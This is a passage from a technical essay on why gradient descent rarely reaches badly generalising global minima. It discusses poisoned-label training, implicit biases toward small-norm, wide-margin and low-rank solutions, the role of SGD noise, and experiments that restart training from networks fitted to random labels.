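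### How hard is it to reach them?

Gradient descent can reach bad minima fairly easily when the objective favours them. Huang and colleagues reached them on SVHN by changing only the poison factor. Zhang and colleagues found that optimisation stays easy when all the labels are random. Du and colleagues' theorem about very wide networks also holds for any labels, so it covers a training set combined with wrongly labelled extra examples. Computational difficulty therefore doesn't explain why ordinary training rarely reaches bad minima.

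Still, poisoned training can fail to fit all its data. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) describes training a ResNet-50 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs plus an attack set. With Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, zero training error was hard to reach once the attack set had more than 2,500 photographs. A ResNet-50 has over 20 million weights, so the cause was probably the optimiser or its settings rather than a lack of capacity.

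Poisoned training also takes time to have its full effect. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, applied it to a network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10. Early on, the poison only worsened the losses on the training, poison and validation images alike. The losses on the poison and validation images diverged strongly only after about 30,000 steps, when the network began to overfit. This delay makes sense because the training and poison images show the same kinds of objects. A general rule that improves one term of the loss worsens the other, so the network can do well on both only by learning to tell individual images apart.

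### How close are the bad minima?

Huang and colleagues write that bad minima lie close to every saved point of the swiss-roll run, and illustrate this with a map of the saved points and the minima. They made the map with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that near neighbours tend to stay together. t-SNE adjusts its scale around each point to cover a chosen number of neighbours, here about 30, however far away they are. The same gap on the map can therefore represent a short distance in weight space in one place and a long one in another.

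Merkulov and Oseledets suspected that bad minima are usually farther from the starting point than good ones. For each network and dataset, they did 200 ordinary runs and 200 with the corrupted data, and found that the norm of the weights grew larger in the corrupted runs. This supports their view only indirectly, because the norm measures distance from zero rather than from the starting point. The corrupted training set was also about twice as large, so each epoch had about twice as many updates, which may account for part of the difference.

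Both claims could be true, since a bad minimum may be near the initial weights but farther away than a good one. Very wide networks should have bad minima near their initial weights, because in Du and colleagues' proof the weights barely move during training, whatever the labels are.

### Going back to the original loss

Ordinary training follows the gradient of the original loss, which doesn't depend on the poison set, so that gradient may never point towards the minima that poisoned training finds. When Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without attacking data, its average test accuracy was between 79 and 85 percent for each of four ways of drawing the initial weights.

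Extra data can also lead training to unusually good minima. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025), a fully connected network trained on 60 MNIST digits reached 67.5 percent test accuracy, while the same architecture trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7 percent. The second network also fits the 60 digits, so it is a global minimum of the smaller problem too, but we wouldn't expect training on those 60 alone to find it. Likewise, reaching a bad minimum with thousands of wrong labels doesn't show that training would reach it without them.

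Merkulov and Oseledets removed the corrupted data after their networks had reached a bad solution, then continued training on the original set. With full-batch gradient descent, test accuracy stayed very low, as expected where the original gradient is almost zero. SGD, however, usually moved the network to a solution that generalised well. They infer that the bad minima are very narrow, and Huang and colleagues likewise attribute SGD's success to the small basins around bad minima.

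SGD does not always recover, however. Liu and colleagues started it from networks fitted to random labels, and it reached bad minima with the original loss and no extra data.

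## Which solution does gradient descent choose from a small random start?

From small random weights, gradient descent tends to reach solutions that are simple in some measurable way, such as a small norm, a wide margin or a low rank. For linear models this is a theorem, and the example with three weights is small enough to show why. Its training inputs are $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$, both with target 1. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, the gradient is

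$$\nabla L(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w\cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

Each term is a training input multiplied by a number, so every step adds some combination of the two inputs to the weights. The direction $(1,-1,-1)$ is perpendicular to both inputs, so no combination of them can move the weights along it. If the starting weights have a part along that direction, training doesn't change it.

Suppose training starts at zero with a learning rate of 0.1. Both predictions are 0 and should be 1, so the first step moves the weights to $(0.2, 0.1, 0.1)$ and both predictions to 0.3. Every later step removes 30 percent of the remaining error, and the weights approach $(2/3, 1/3, 1/3)$. This is the perfect fit with the smallest norm, about 0.82. Any other perfect fit adds a multiple of the perpendicular direction, so its norm is larger by Pythagoras's theorem. Soudry and colleagues point out that gradient descent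 from zero reaches the smallest-norm fit in every such least-squares problem.

Suppose training starts at $(-10, 10, 10)$, which lies along the perpendicular direction. Both predictions are again 0, so gradient descent takes exactly the same steps as it did from zero and ends near $(-9.33, 10.33, 10.33)$. These weights also fit both examples. But on the new input $(1,0,0)$ they give $-9.33$, while the run from zero gives 0.67 and the good fit $(1,0,0)$ gives 1.

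In both runs, training moved the weights by 0.82, the shortest distance to any perfect fit. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, cite proofs that gradient descent reaches the nearest perfect fit in least-squares problems generally. They add that very wide networks behave much like linear models near their starting weights. Training from a small random start therefore ends close to the smallest-norm fit, because the start is close to zero.

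### Removing what the data cannot see

Weight decay gradually removes the leftover part of the start. It adds $\lambda w$ to the gradient, so each step multiplies that part by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the leftover part shrinks by 0.1% per step. If it starts at $-10$ times the perpendicular direction, it shrinks to about $-3.7$ times after 1,000 steps and $-0.07$ times after 5,000. Weight decay also makes the fit slightly worse, with training predictions of about 0.997 instead of 1. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* describes weight decay as a background force towards zero that only strong gradients overcome.

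Data augmentation can make the loss depend on the leftover part. Suppose the second number in each input is incidental, and we add a copy of the first input with that number halved, $(1, 0.5, 0)$, and keep its target at 1. The bad weights predict about $-4.17$ on this copy, so they no longer fit the training data. Three independent inputs now determine all three weights, so gradient descent reaches $(1,0,0)$ from any start.

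Some extra inputs don't help. The average of the two original inputs, $(1, 0.5, 0.5)$, is a combination of them, so every perfect fit, including the bad one, already predicts 1 on it.

Changing the optimiser can also change the result. SGD and momentum still add only combinations of the training inputs to the weights, so from zero they reach the same smallest-norm fit. Adam uses a separate step size for each weight, so it may reach a different one. A simplified version of Adam that always moves every weight by the same amount would go from zero to $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, which fits both examples but isn't the smallest-norm fit.

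### The widest margin

Under cross-entropy loss, a classifier's weights keep growing after a perfect fit, so we have to ask which direction they grow in. For a linear classifier on separable data, Soudry and colleagues proved that after $t$ steps

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\rho(t)$ grows much more slowly than $\log t$, and for almost all datasets stays bounded. The vector $\hat{w}$ gives the maximum-margin separator, the boundary whose distance from the nearest training point is as large as possible.

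This happens because, with this loss, an example's pull on the weights shrinks exponentially as its lead grows, once that lead is large. An example with a lead of 5 pulls about 150 times as hard as an equally long one with a lead of 10. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary therefore dominate the gradient and push the boundary away from themselves. The contribution of the starting weights stays the same size while the rest grows without limit, so the starting weights eventually stop mattering.

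Convergence to the maximum-margin direction can be very slow. The distance from it shrinks like $1/\log t$, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. We can see this by turning the three-weight example into a classification problem, with both inputs in the positive class and the sign of $w\cdot x$ as the prediction. The maximum-margin direction is $(2,1,1)$, which puts $(1,0,0)$ in the positive class too. Starting from $(-10,10,10)$ with a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent classifies both training examples correctly after one step, but it takes about 11 million steps to classify $(1,0,0)$ as positive.

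Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, its training error fell from 0.07 percent to zero and its validation error from 9.1 to 8.9 percent. Validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18 over the same period because the weights grew, which increases the loss on every image the network still gets wrong. These results fit the theory, but accuracy improved little after the network fit the training data perfectly, by only 0.02 points from epoch 2,000 to 4,000.

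As with least squares, Adam behaves differently from gradient descent. On a small two-dimensional dataset with one coordinate stretched 20-fold, gradient descent converged to the maximum-margin separator, but Adam was still at a different separator after two million epochs.

### What carries over to ReLU networks

Lyu and Li extended the margin result to networks with several layers of weights. They assume that multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$, for some fixed $L$. A ReLU network with $L$ layers satisfies this if it has no biases, the constants that a unit normally adds to its weighted input. Because larger weights alone can increase every lead, they study the normalised margin

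$$\bar\gamma(w) = \frac{\min_i m_i(w)}{\lVert w\rVert^{L}}$$

where $m_i(w)$ is the lead of the correct class on training example $i$. Their theorem applies once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every example is classified correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and the difference between the two versions shrinks to zero.

The proof splits each movement of the weights into a change of length and a change of direction. Lengthening the weights does not change the normalised margin, and Lyu and Li show that any change of direction raises the smoothed margin. Since the margin has an upper limit, the direction must come to satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are the first-order conditions for maximising the margin.

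For a linear classifier, only the maximum-margin separator satisfies those conditions. A deep network can have many KKT points that don't maximize the margin, and Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct cases where gradient descent doesn't reach the maximum. Their proof covers ReLU networks only for infinitely small steps, because the version for ordinary gradient descent requires a smooth network. They leave open whether the result holds for networks with biases, although the margin also grew in their experiments on those networks.

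The theorem does not assume that the labels are true, so it also covers a bias-free network that has memorised random labels. That network's margin would grow while its test accuracy stayed at chance. A network at a bad minimum could likewise widen its margin without ever generalising well. The theorem also applies only after the network has fitted its training data, so it does not explain how training reached a good fit.

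Even where the theorem applies, the effect can be slow. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST with a constant learning rate, the normalised margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When Lyu and Li raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 and the training loss dropped below $10^{-800}$.

### Low rank from small weights

Matrix factorisation shows that changing the architecture can change the solution, even with the same algorithm and loss. Suppose we know that three entries of a two-by-two table are 1, and want to predict the fourth. Any number fits the data. If we train the four entries directly, starting from zero, the missing entry stays at 0 because the loss doesn't depend on it.

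Now write the table as a product of two matrices, $W = W_2W_1$, and train both from tiny random values. This is a network with two layers and no activation function. It can still represent every two-by-two table, but as the starting values shrink towards zero, the missing entry ends closer and closer to 1. The completed table then has two identical rows and a rank of one. (The rank is the number of rows that are not combinations of the others.)

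The low rank comes from the way the two layers multiply. The gradient for each layer contains the other layer as a factor, so when both are tiny, growth is slow at first and then accelerates like compound interest. In the simplest case, each independent pattern in the matrix has a target strength $s$, and its current strength $p$ follows

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p\,(s-p)$$

While $p$ is small it grows like $e^{2st}$, so strong patterns grow much faster than weak ones. Take two patterns with target strengths of 3 and 1, both starting at one millionth. The strong one is half learned at time 2.5, when the weak one has reached only 0.00014. If both start at 0.1 instead, the weak one is already at 0.25 when the strong one is half learned. With a tiny start, a single strong pattern can fit all the known entries while the second is still close to zero.

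*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) describes the same order in deep linear networks, which learn the strongest patterns first and memorise noise late in training.

Researchers have had more trouble stating exactly which solution gradient descent finds. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) reported that gradient descent from near zero tends to find solutions with a low nuclear norm, which is the sum of the strengths of a matrix's independent patterns. It conjectured that gradient descent reaches the lowest possible nuclear norm as the starting weights and step size shrink to zero. The paper proved this for the special case where the measurement matrices commute, meaning that multiplying them in any order gives the same result.

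*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) found that nuclear-norm minimisation did not fully describe the results. When few entries were known, factorisations recovered low-rank matrices better than nuclear-norm minimisation did, and adding layers helped further. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) proposed that, with two layers and an infinitely small start, training first finds the best rank-one fit, then increases the rank one step at a time until it fits the data. This greedy search doesn't always give the lowest nuclear norm, and the paper used this to construct counterexamples to the earlier conjecture.

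For deeper linear networks, *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) conjectures a similar sequence, in which training fits a network one unit wide, then two units wide, and so on. According to *InRank* (2023), that paper proves only the first step.

*Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (2024) notes that large starting weights typically make training nearly linear and generalisation poor. With a small start, gradient descent has a robust bias towards low-rank solutions. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) found that gradient descent generalised well in matrix factorisation at every width and depth they tried, while guess and check did worse as width increased.

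### Simple patterns before exceptions

Networks with activation functions also seem to learn strong, widely shared patterns first. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starts. With real data, it got many examples right in almost every run and others wrong in almost every run. When they replaced the inputs with random noise, the examples differed in difficulty by little more than chance would produce. If the network memorised examples one by one, we would expect real examples to look equally hard too.

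They then corrupted between 20 and 80 percent of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high, then fell as the networks fit the wrong labels. The networks had therefore learned much of the general rule before they memorised them.

Arpit and colleagues measured complexity by counting the validation images whose predicted class could change when pixels were altered by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255. Such images lie very close to a decision boundary. Their share rose during training, and rose sharply when the network moved on to fitting the wrong labels. This resembles the contorted boundaries and small islands of bad minima. With true labels, the network has less to memorise after learning the general rule, so it can reach zero training error with fewer islands.

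The speed of memorisation also depends on explicit regularisation. Of the methods tested, dropout, which switches off random units during training, best hindered memorisation of random labels without reducing validation accuracy on real labels.

These experiments establish an order, but not its cause. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposes one, based on the fact that the total gradient is the sum of the gradients for individual examples. Suppose that examples $a$ and $b$ can each improve in two ways, one of which they share. The total gradient is then

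$$g = g_{a} + 2g_{ab} + g_{b}$$

where $g_{ab}$ is the shared part and $g_a$ and $g_b$ each help only one example. The shared part is twice as strong, so the weights behind it change twice as fast.

The same thing happens in the three-weight example. Both training inputs have a 1 in the first position, while the second and third positions are each nonzero in only one of them. Starting from zero, the first weight grows twice as fast as the others and ends at 2/3. With $n$ examples of this kind, the shared weight would end at $n/(n+1)$, so the model's prediction for a new example would approach the correct value of 1 as $n$ grows. If the examples had no shared feature, gradient descent would still fit them all, but the prediction for a new one would stay at zero.

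This account would explain why gradient descent from a random start doesn't find a solution like the bump construction. Each bump lowers the loss on only one example, so it gets much smaller updates than a general rule that lowers the loss on thousands.

It also predicts slower training on random labels. If $m$ examples have equally long gradients, a small step reduces the total loss $m$ times faster when the gradients all point the same way than when they are perpendicular to one another. Chatterjee tested this by training a fully connected network on MNIST with vanilla SGD, at five noise levels from zero to 100 percent random labels. The network reached 100 percent training accuracy at every level, but it took longer with more noise and learned the correctly labelled examples faster than the others.

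In a second experiment, Chatterjee clipped the most extreme gradients for each weight in each batch of 100 examples, so that a few unusual examples could no longer move the weight far. When he clipped at least the two largest and two smallest values, training accuracy never exceeded the share of correct labels. With a quarter of the labels randomised, for example, that share is about 77.5 percent, because some random labels are correct by chance. The network could therefore learn the correct labels but largely stopped memorising the wrong ones.

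This is better evidence than a correlation, because Chatterjee changed the proposed cause and saw memorisation fall. Still, MNIST is an easy dataset. Chatterjee also measured the gradients directly, using 400 examples and 600 weights, and called the differences "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so". Chatterjee and Zielinski later found in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* that gradients were much more similar on real datasets than on random ones in several common image networks. But *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) quotes their earlier conclusion that the connection between aligned gradients and generalisation "is complicated".

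The explanation is also incomplete, because whether two examples have similar gradients depends on the architecture and the current weights. Coherence can explain how gradient descent amplifies similarities that the network already responds to, but not why those similarities are useful for the task.

### Does the randomness of SGD matter?

These mechanisms all work without random batches, though many researchers have credited the noise in SGD with steering training towards good minima. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) tested that explanation by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every batch.

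With the same settings and number of epochs, full-batch training lowered validation accuracy from 95.70 percent to 75.42 percent. But a full batch allows only one update per epoch, so this run had 300 updates instead of 117,000. Geiping and colleagues describe such models as neither training nor generalising well, so the low accuracy doesn't indicate a bad global minimum or support the noise explanation.

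They closed the gap in stages. They trained for ten times as many epochs with a gentler learning-rate schedule, then limited the length of each gradient to stop the loss from suddenly jumping. Finally, they doubled the learning rate and added a penalty on the gradients of fixed blocks of images:

$$L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert\nabla L_k(w)\rVert^2$$

Here $L_k$ is the average loss on block $k$ and $K$ is the number of blocks. Earlier theoretical work derived this formula as an approximation to the effect of training on small batches with a finite learning rate $\eta$. The penalty uses the same blocks throughout training, so it adds no randomness.

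| Training method | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| With gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| With penalty on blocks of 128 and higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| With penalty on blocks of 32 and higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

So most of the gap came from optimisation, and the penalty and higher learning rate accounted for less than two points. Adding the penalty to ordinary SGD made almost no difference, as we would expect if small batches already have much the same effect. The final full-batch recipe also matched or beat SGD on two larger ResNets and a DenseNet, and came within about half a point of it on a VGG-16.

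These runs still used random crops and flips, so Geiping and colleagues removed those as well. Without augmentation, full-batch training reached 89.17 percent, compared with 84.32 percent for SGD with its default settings and 90.07 percent for SGD with a tuned learning rate. They also made ten altered copies of each image in advance and trained on this fixed set, where full-batch training reached 95.11 percent and SGD reached 95.20 percent.

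Random batches are therefore not necessary for good generalisation on CIFAR-10. The experiment doesn't show that plain gradient descent is enough for the best results, because the final recipe explicitly replaces one effect of small batches. But the remaining differences are too small to matter for whether training reaches bad minima. Chatterjee also found that full-batch training on MNIST generalised much as SGD did.

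Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, also reports a modest advantage for small batches, with a generalisation gap of 1.61 percentage points between small and large batches in small-scale experiments. Noise may matter more for leaving a bad minimum than for avoiding one, since SGD usually escaped in Merkulov and Oseledets's experiments and full-batch gradient descent did not.

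### When the preference doesn't suit the data

A preference for simple solutions helps only if the true rule is simple in the same sense. In the three-weight example, the weights $(0,1,1)$ also fit both training points. If they were the true rule, the correct answer on $(1,0,0)$ would be 0, and the smallest-norm prediction of 0.67 would be off by 0.67, compared with 0.33 if the true rule were $(1,0,0)$. If the true rule were $(-9,10,10)$, even the bad start at $(-10,10,10)$ would lead to a better prediction than a start at zero.

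The two-by-two table has the same problem. Factorisation from a tiny start fills in the missing entry with a value near 1, which is right if the table has rank one. If the missing entry is really 0, training the entries directly gives the right answer instead. We can't tell from the three known entries which method is better. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* likewise acknowledges that no guarantee of stable learning can hold for every dataset.

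For realistic networks, researchers don't yet agree on which measure of simplicity matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats deep learning theory as a set of partly overlapping explanations, each with its own assumptions. For example, a proof that relies on the weights of a very wide network barely moving may explain why training converges, but not how the network learns useful features.

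Gradient descent's tendencies towards small weights and low sharpness can also conflict. Matveev, Fojtík and colleagues found this when training with learning rates close to the limit of stability, according to a summary in *Paper Deep Dive* (2026) from the Chair for Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence. Generalisation was best when the two tendencies were balanced, and neither alone was enough to explain why the networks generalised.

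## What happens when training starts from a network fitted to random labels?

A network that first fits random labels and then trains on the true ones can end at a bad global minimum, even though the second stage uses only the original images, their true labels and the ordinary loss. Liu and colleagues found this with vanilla SGD, meaning SGD without momentum, weight decay or data augmentation. When they added all three to the second stage, the network generalised as well as one that had started from random weights. They concluded that explicit regularisation contributes far more to the success of large networks than researchers had thought. Their results show that the training recipe matters, but part of the recovery probably comes from larger steps rather than from regularisation.

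### The experiment

We can easily start SGD at a bad minimum if we have already built one, for instance with a poisoned loss. Liu and colleagues wanted a starting point that anyone could construct without knowing the true labels. They made $R$ copies of every training image, set a random $N$ percent of the pixels in each copy to zero, and gave each copy its own label, drawn uniformly at random. Two copies of the same ship image might be labeled "frog" and "truck".

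A network with random initial weights then trains on these copies with vanilla SGD until it fits all their labels, or until it stops improving if the architecture can't fit them all. The second stage starts from the resulting weights, called the random-label start, and trains the network on the original images with their true labels.

Larger values of $R$ make the starting point worse. With $R=5$, a network has to memorise 250,000 random labels for CIFAR-10 instead of 50,000, and tell apart copies that differ in only a few pixels. When Liu and colleagues zeroed 10 percent of the pixels and raised $R$, the final test accuracy of vanilla SGD fell, quickly at first and then more slowly. SGD with momentum, weight decay and augmentation reached the same accuracy for every value of $R$ they tried. They didn't try very large values because the time needed to fit the copies grows in proportion to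 $R$.

The study covers four architectures (VGG-16, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-40) and four datasets: CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes; CINIC-10, which has 90,000 training images; and a restricted version of ImageNet with about 123,000 training images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Liu and colleagues ran every setup with five random seeds. On the two CIFAR datasets, the learning rate was 0.1 for the first 150 epochs, 0.01 for the next 100 and 0.001 for the last 100.

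Vanilla SGD fitted the true labels from either start in nearly every case, and about equally fast. But test accuracy was up to 40 percentage points lower from the random-label start, with the largest losses on CIFAR-100. DenseNet-40 lost less than the other architectures. Networks from the random-label start were also easier to fool with tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the images, as we would expect if their decision boundaries ran close to the data.

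For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues tested every combination of the three ingredients:

| Added to vanilla SGD | Test accuracy, random start | Test accuracy, random-label start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
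| Weight decay and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Average training accuracy was at least 99.99 percent in all 16 cases, so the network with 56.0 percent test accuracy is a clear example of a bad global minimum. Each ingredient alone recovers most of the lost test accuracy. Momentum is enough by itself, since the remaining difference of 0.2 points is about the size of the variation between runs, although Liu and colleagues summarize the table in a poster by saying that any two of the three are enough. Weight decay alone is the least reliable, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points from the random-label start, compared with less than 1 point for every other combination.

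### How far do the weights move?

Liu and colleagues also measured how far each run moved the weights, using the distance

$$d(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 - W_2\rVert}{\lVert W_2\rVert}$$

where $W_1$ is the start and $W_2$ is the end. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, vanilla SGD moved about 0.2 from the random-label start, while the full recipe moved about 12.4. Liu and colleagues interpret this as vanilla SGD making only a small repair to a bad network, just enough to fit the true labels. Much of the start therefore survives, as it does in the linear model with three weights.

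The two numbers exaggerate the difference, because the formula divides by the length of the final weights, which weight decay shrinks. A distance of 12.4 is possible only if the starting weights were between 11.4 and 13.4 times as long as the final ones. Dividing by the length of the starting weights instead gives a distance of about 0.2 for vanilla SGD and about 1 for the full recipe. The full recipe still moved the weights farther, but by a factor of about 5 rather than 60.

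Even that movement might be mostly shrinkage, since weights that shrank to about a thirteenth of their length without changing direction would also give a distance of 12.4. Such shrinkage would hardly change a ResNet's output, because its batch normalisation layers rescale each unit's signal to a standard size. The recovery in test accuracy is therefore much better evidence that the network left the bad solution.

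The claim that bad solutions lie close to random starting points needs the same caution. Fitting random labels from a random start moved ResNet-18 by 0.87 times the length of its final weight vector, and fitting true labels with vanilla SGD moved it by 0.95 times that length. Liu and colleagues conclude that bad models are easy to find from almost anywhere. But the distance from all-zero weights to any network is exactly 1 on this scale, so 0.87 is not especially close. Bad solutions do seem to be about as near as good ones by this measure.

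### Is it really regularisation?

Momentum is a problem for the conclusion that explicit regularisation rescues the network. It doesn't penalise any solution or alter the data. Instead, it keeps a decaying sum of past gradients and moves the weights along that sum:

$$v \leftarrow 0.9\,v + g, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta v$$

Here $g$ is the current gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate. If the gradient stayed the same, $v$ would grow to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ times the gradient's size. A learning rate of 0.1 with momentum therefore acts much like a learning rate of 1 without it, in directions where the gradient is steady. We would need a run of vanilla SGD with a learning rate near 1 to separate the two explanations, and the table doesn't include one.

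Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a very large learning rate for a few iterations, or an unusual schedule, might help vanilla SGD recover from a bad start. They used standard decaying schedules to separate the effect of regularisation from that of the learning rate. That is sensible, but adding momentum changes the effective step size even when $\eta$ stays at 0.1.

Two of the four NeurIPS reviewers of Liu and colleagues' paper were also concerned about the learning rate. One suspected that the bad solution might be fragile. The first stage ends with a low learning rate and the second begins with a high one, which could push the network out of a minimum it would otherwise stay in. This reviewer asked for runs with a constant rate.

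The other reviewer argued that a large learning rate might be enough to make the network "forget" its start. Runs with the full recipe also spend many epochs on a plateau, unable to fit the training data until the learning rate drops, and the extra time might help them escape. The reviewer also asked how the settings had been chosen. If they were chosen for fast convergence, they should have included no momentum or weight decay, because vanilla SGD converged fastest.

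In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, the three authors said that they had tuned only for fast convergence, never to help SGD escape or get stuck. They said that a lower learning rate would give the same results more slowly and that a higher one would not reach the best accuracy. The second reviewer had asked whether a higher rate would let the network leave the bad start. The reply doesn't answer this, because a network could leave the bad start without reaching 95 percent accuracy. The authors also said that zeroing pixels was not crucial, since adding noise had similar effects.

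The meta-review of Liu and colleagues' paper recommended saying that explicit regularisation "can be", rather than "is", stronger than implicit bias. It added that regularisation may trade off against the learning rate in networks with batch normalisation. If the weights of a layer double in length, batch normalisation keeps the output the same, but the gradient halves. Each step is then half as long while the weights are twice as long, so it turns them only a quarter as far. Weight decay has the opposite effect, because it shrinks the weights and so makes each step turn them further.

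Fitting random labels lengthens the weights. The distances for ResNet-18 imply that its weights were between 2.3 and 4.6 times as long after the first stage as at the random start. If every layer grew by that much, the same learning rate would at first change the weights' direction 5 to 21 times more slowly. Vanilla SGD may therefore stay near the random-label start partly because its steps are too small relative to the weights.

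Augmentation better supports Liu and colleagues' conclusion. It raised test accuracy from 56.0 to 89.4 percent without changing the learning rate or directly shrinking the weights. With random crops and flips, the network can no longer fit the training data by memorising one exact version of each image. But augmentation also delays when the network fits all its training data and the gradient fades, so the reviewer's point about extra time applies here too.

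### An earlier experiment and a reproduction

Liao, Miranda and colleagues had already pretrained networks on partly wrong labels in *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks* (2018). They randomly swapped some of the CIFAR-10 labels among the images, trained a five-layer convolutional network on them for 30 epochs, and then trained it on the correct labels for 80 epochs. They compared networks at the same training loss, about 0.006. All had zero training error, but the more labels had been swapped, the worse the network did on the test set. Networks that started from larger random weights also did worse.

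Liao and colleagues thought the networks differed in a way that the training loss didn't show. Increasing the length of the weights is enough to lower the cross-entropy loss, so two networks may have the same loss even though one separates the classes less well. The researchers rescaled every layer's weights to length 1 and computed the losses again. The training losses now differed between networks, and the test losses were an almost perfectly linear function of them. It may therefore be possible to detect a bad minimum from the training data by correcting for the length of the weights.

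The test set is still needed, because a small gap between training and test losses after rescaling doesn't guarantee a small gap in classification error. A network trained on random labels also had nearly equal training and test losses after rescaling, but its classification error was zero on the training set and at chance on the test set.

One reviewer cited this work as evidence that the central finding wasn't new. In their NeurIPS reply, the authors noted that the earlier kind of bad start raised test cross-entropy by less than 0.1, while theirs lowered accuracy by up to 40 points. They attributed the larger effect to making all the labels random, adding several copies of each image, and training until the network fitted them all. They had also found that regularisation completely removed the effect of the earlier kind of bad start.

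Coelho, Carvalho and three colleagues independently reproduced the main result for a 2021 reproducibility challenge. They rewrote Liu and colleagues' PyTorch experiment in another software library, JAX, and trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five seeds. Vanilla SGD again reached a bad minimum from the random-label start, while the full recipe recovered. To save computing time, they didn't test the ingredients separately, so the evidence for the momentum result still comes from the original runs.

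Coelho and colleagues found weight norms of about $10^5$ in their reproduction, while the original paper's plots show values of about $10^{50}$, which is too large for the 32-bit numbers that networks normally use. Two other measures of complexity also differed. They also noticed that the original code zeroes one colour channel of a pixel rather than the whole pixel, which leaves coloured specks instead of black ones. They kept this behaviour, and it probably matters little if other kinds of noise work too.

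### Starting from weights that are too large

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) tests a much wider range of learning rates, but its bad start is large random weights instead of a network fitted to random labels. Das, Beneventano and colleagues trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with initial weights scaled from 0.1 to 2.5 times the standard size. With vanilla SGD, a deliberately low learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, test accuracy fell from 85.0 percent at the smallest scale to 58.6 percent at the largest. Training accuracy was above 99.5 percent at every scale.

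The table below gives the difference in test accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst starting scales. A small difference means the starting scale no longer matters.

| Training method | Batches of 16 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| The same for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 | 21.9 | about 26 |
| SGD with momentum, learning rate 0.001 | 10.9 | about 25 |
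| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, weight penalty 0.001 | 0.4 | 17.4 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, weight penalty 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

These results support the idea that momentum works mainly by enlarging the steps. For both batch sizes, adding momentum at a learning rate of 0.001 has almost the same effect as raising the rate tenfold without momentum. Larger steps also reduce the influence of the starting point without any explicit regularisation, as the second reviewer had suspected. The run with a rate of 0.1 and batches of 16 is weaker evidence, though, because its training accuracy was only about 91 percent.

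Training for a long time at a low learning rate does very little to help the network escape the bad minimum. This counts against the reviewer's other suggestion, that time on a plateau could explain the escape, at least when the steps are small. Time on a plateau at a high learning rate could still explain it, because the weights keep moving there.

Weight decay and step size work together. Das and colleagues measure the total effect of weight decay as

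$$T = \lambda \sum_k \eta_k$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$. In a simple linear network, the imbalance between the layers, which otherwise preserves a trace of the start, shrinks exponentially as $T$ grows. In the ResNet with batches of 128, a total of about 0.94 left a spread of 17.4 points, while a total of about 4.7 reduced it to less than 1 point.

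In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, the learning rates add up to about 6,300 over 350 epochs and the weight decay was 0.0005, so the same formula gives a $T$ of about 3.1. This is between the two values above and fits the partial, variable recovery with weight decay alone. Momentum would raise the effective $T$ to about 31, which is more than enough for recovery. The comparison is rough because one start has oversized weights and the other has memorised labels.

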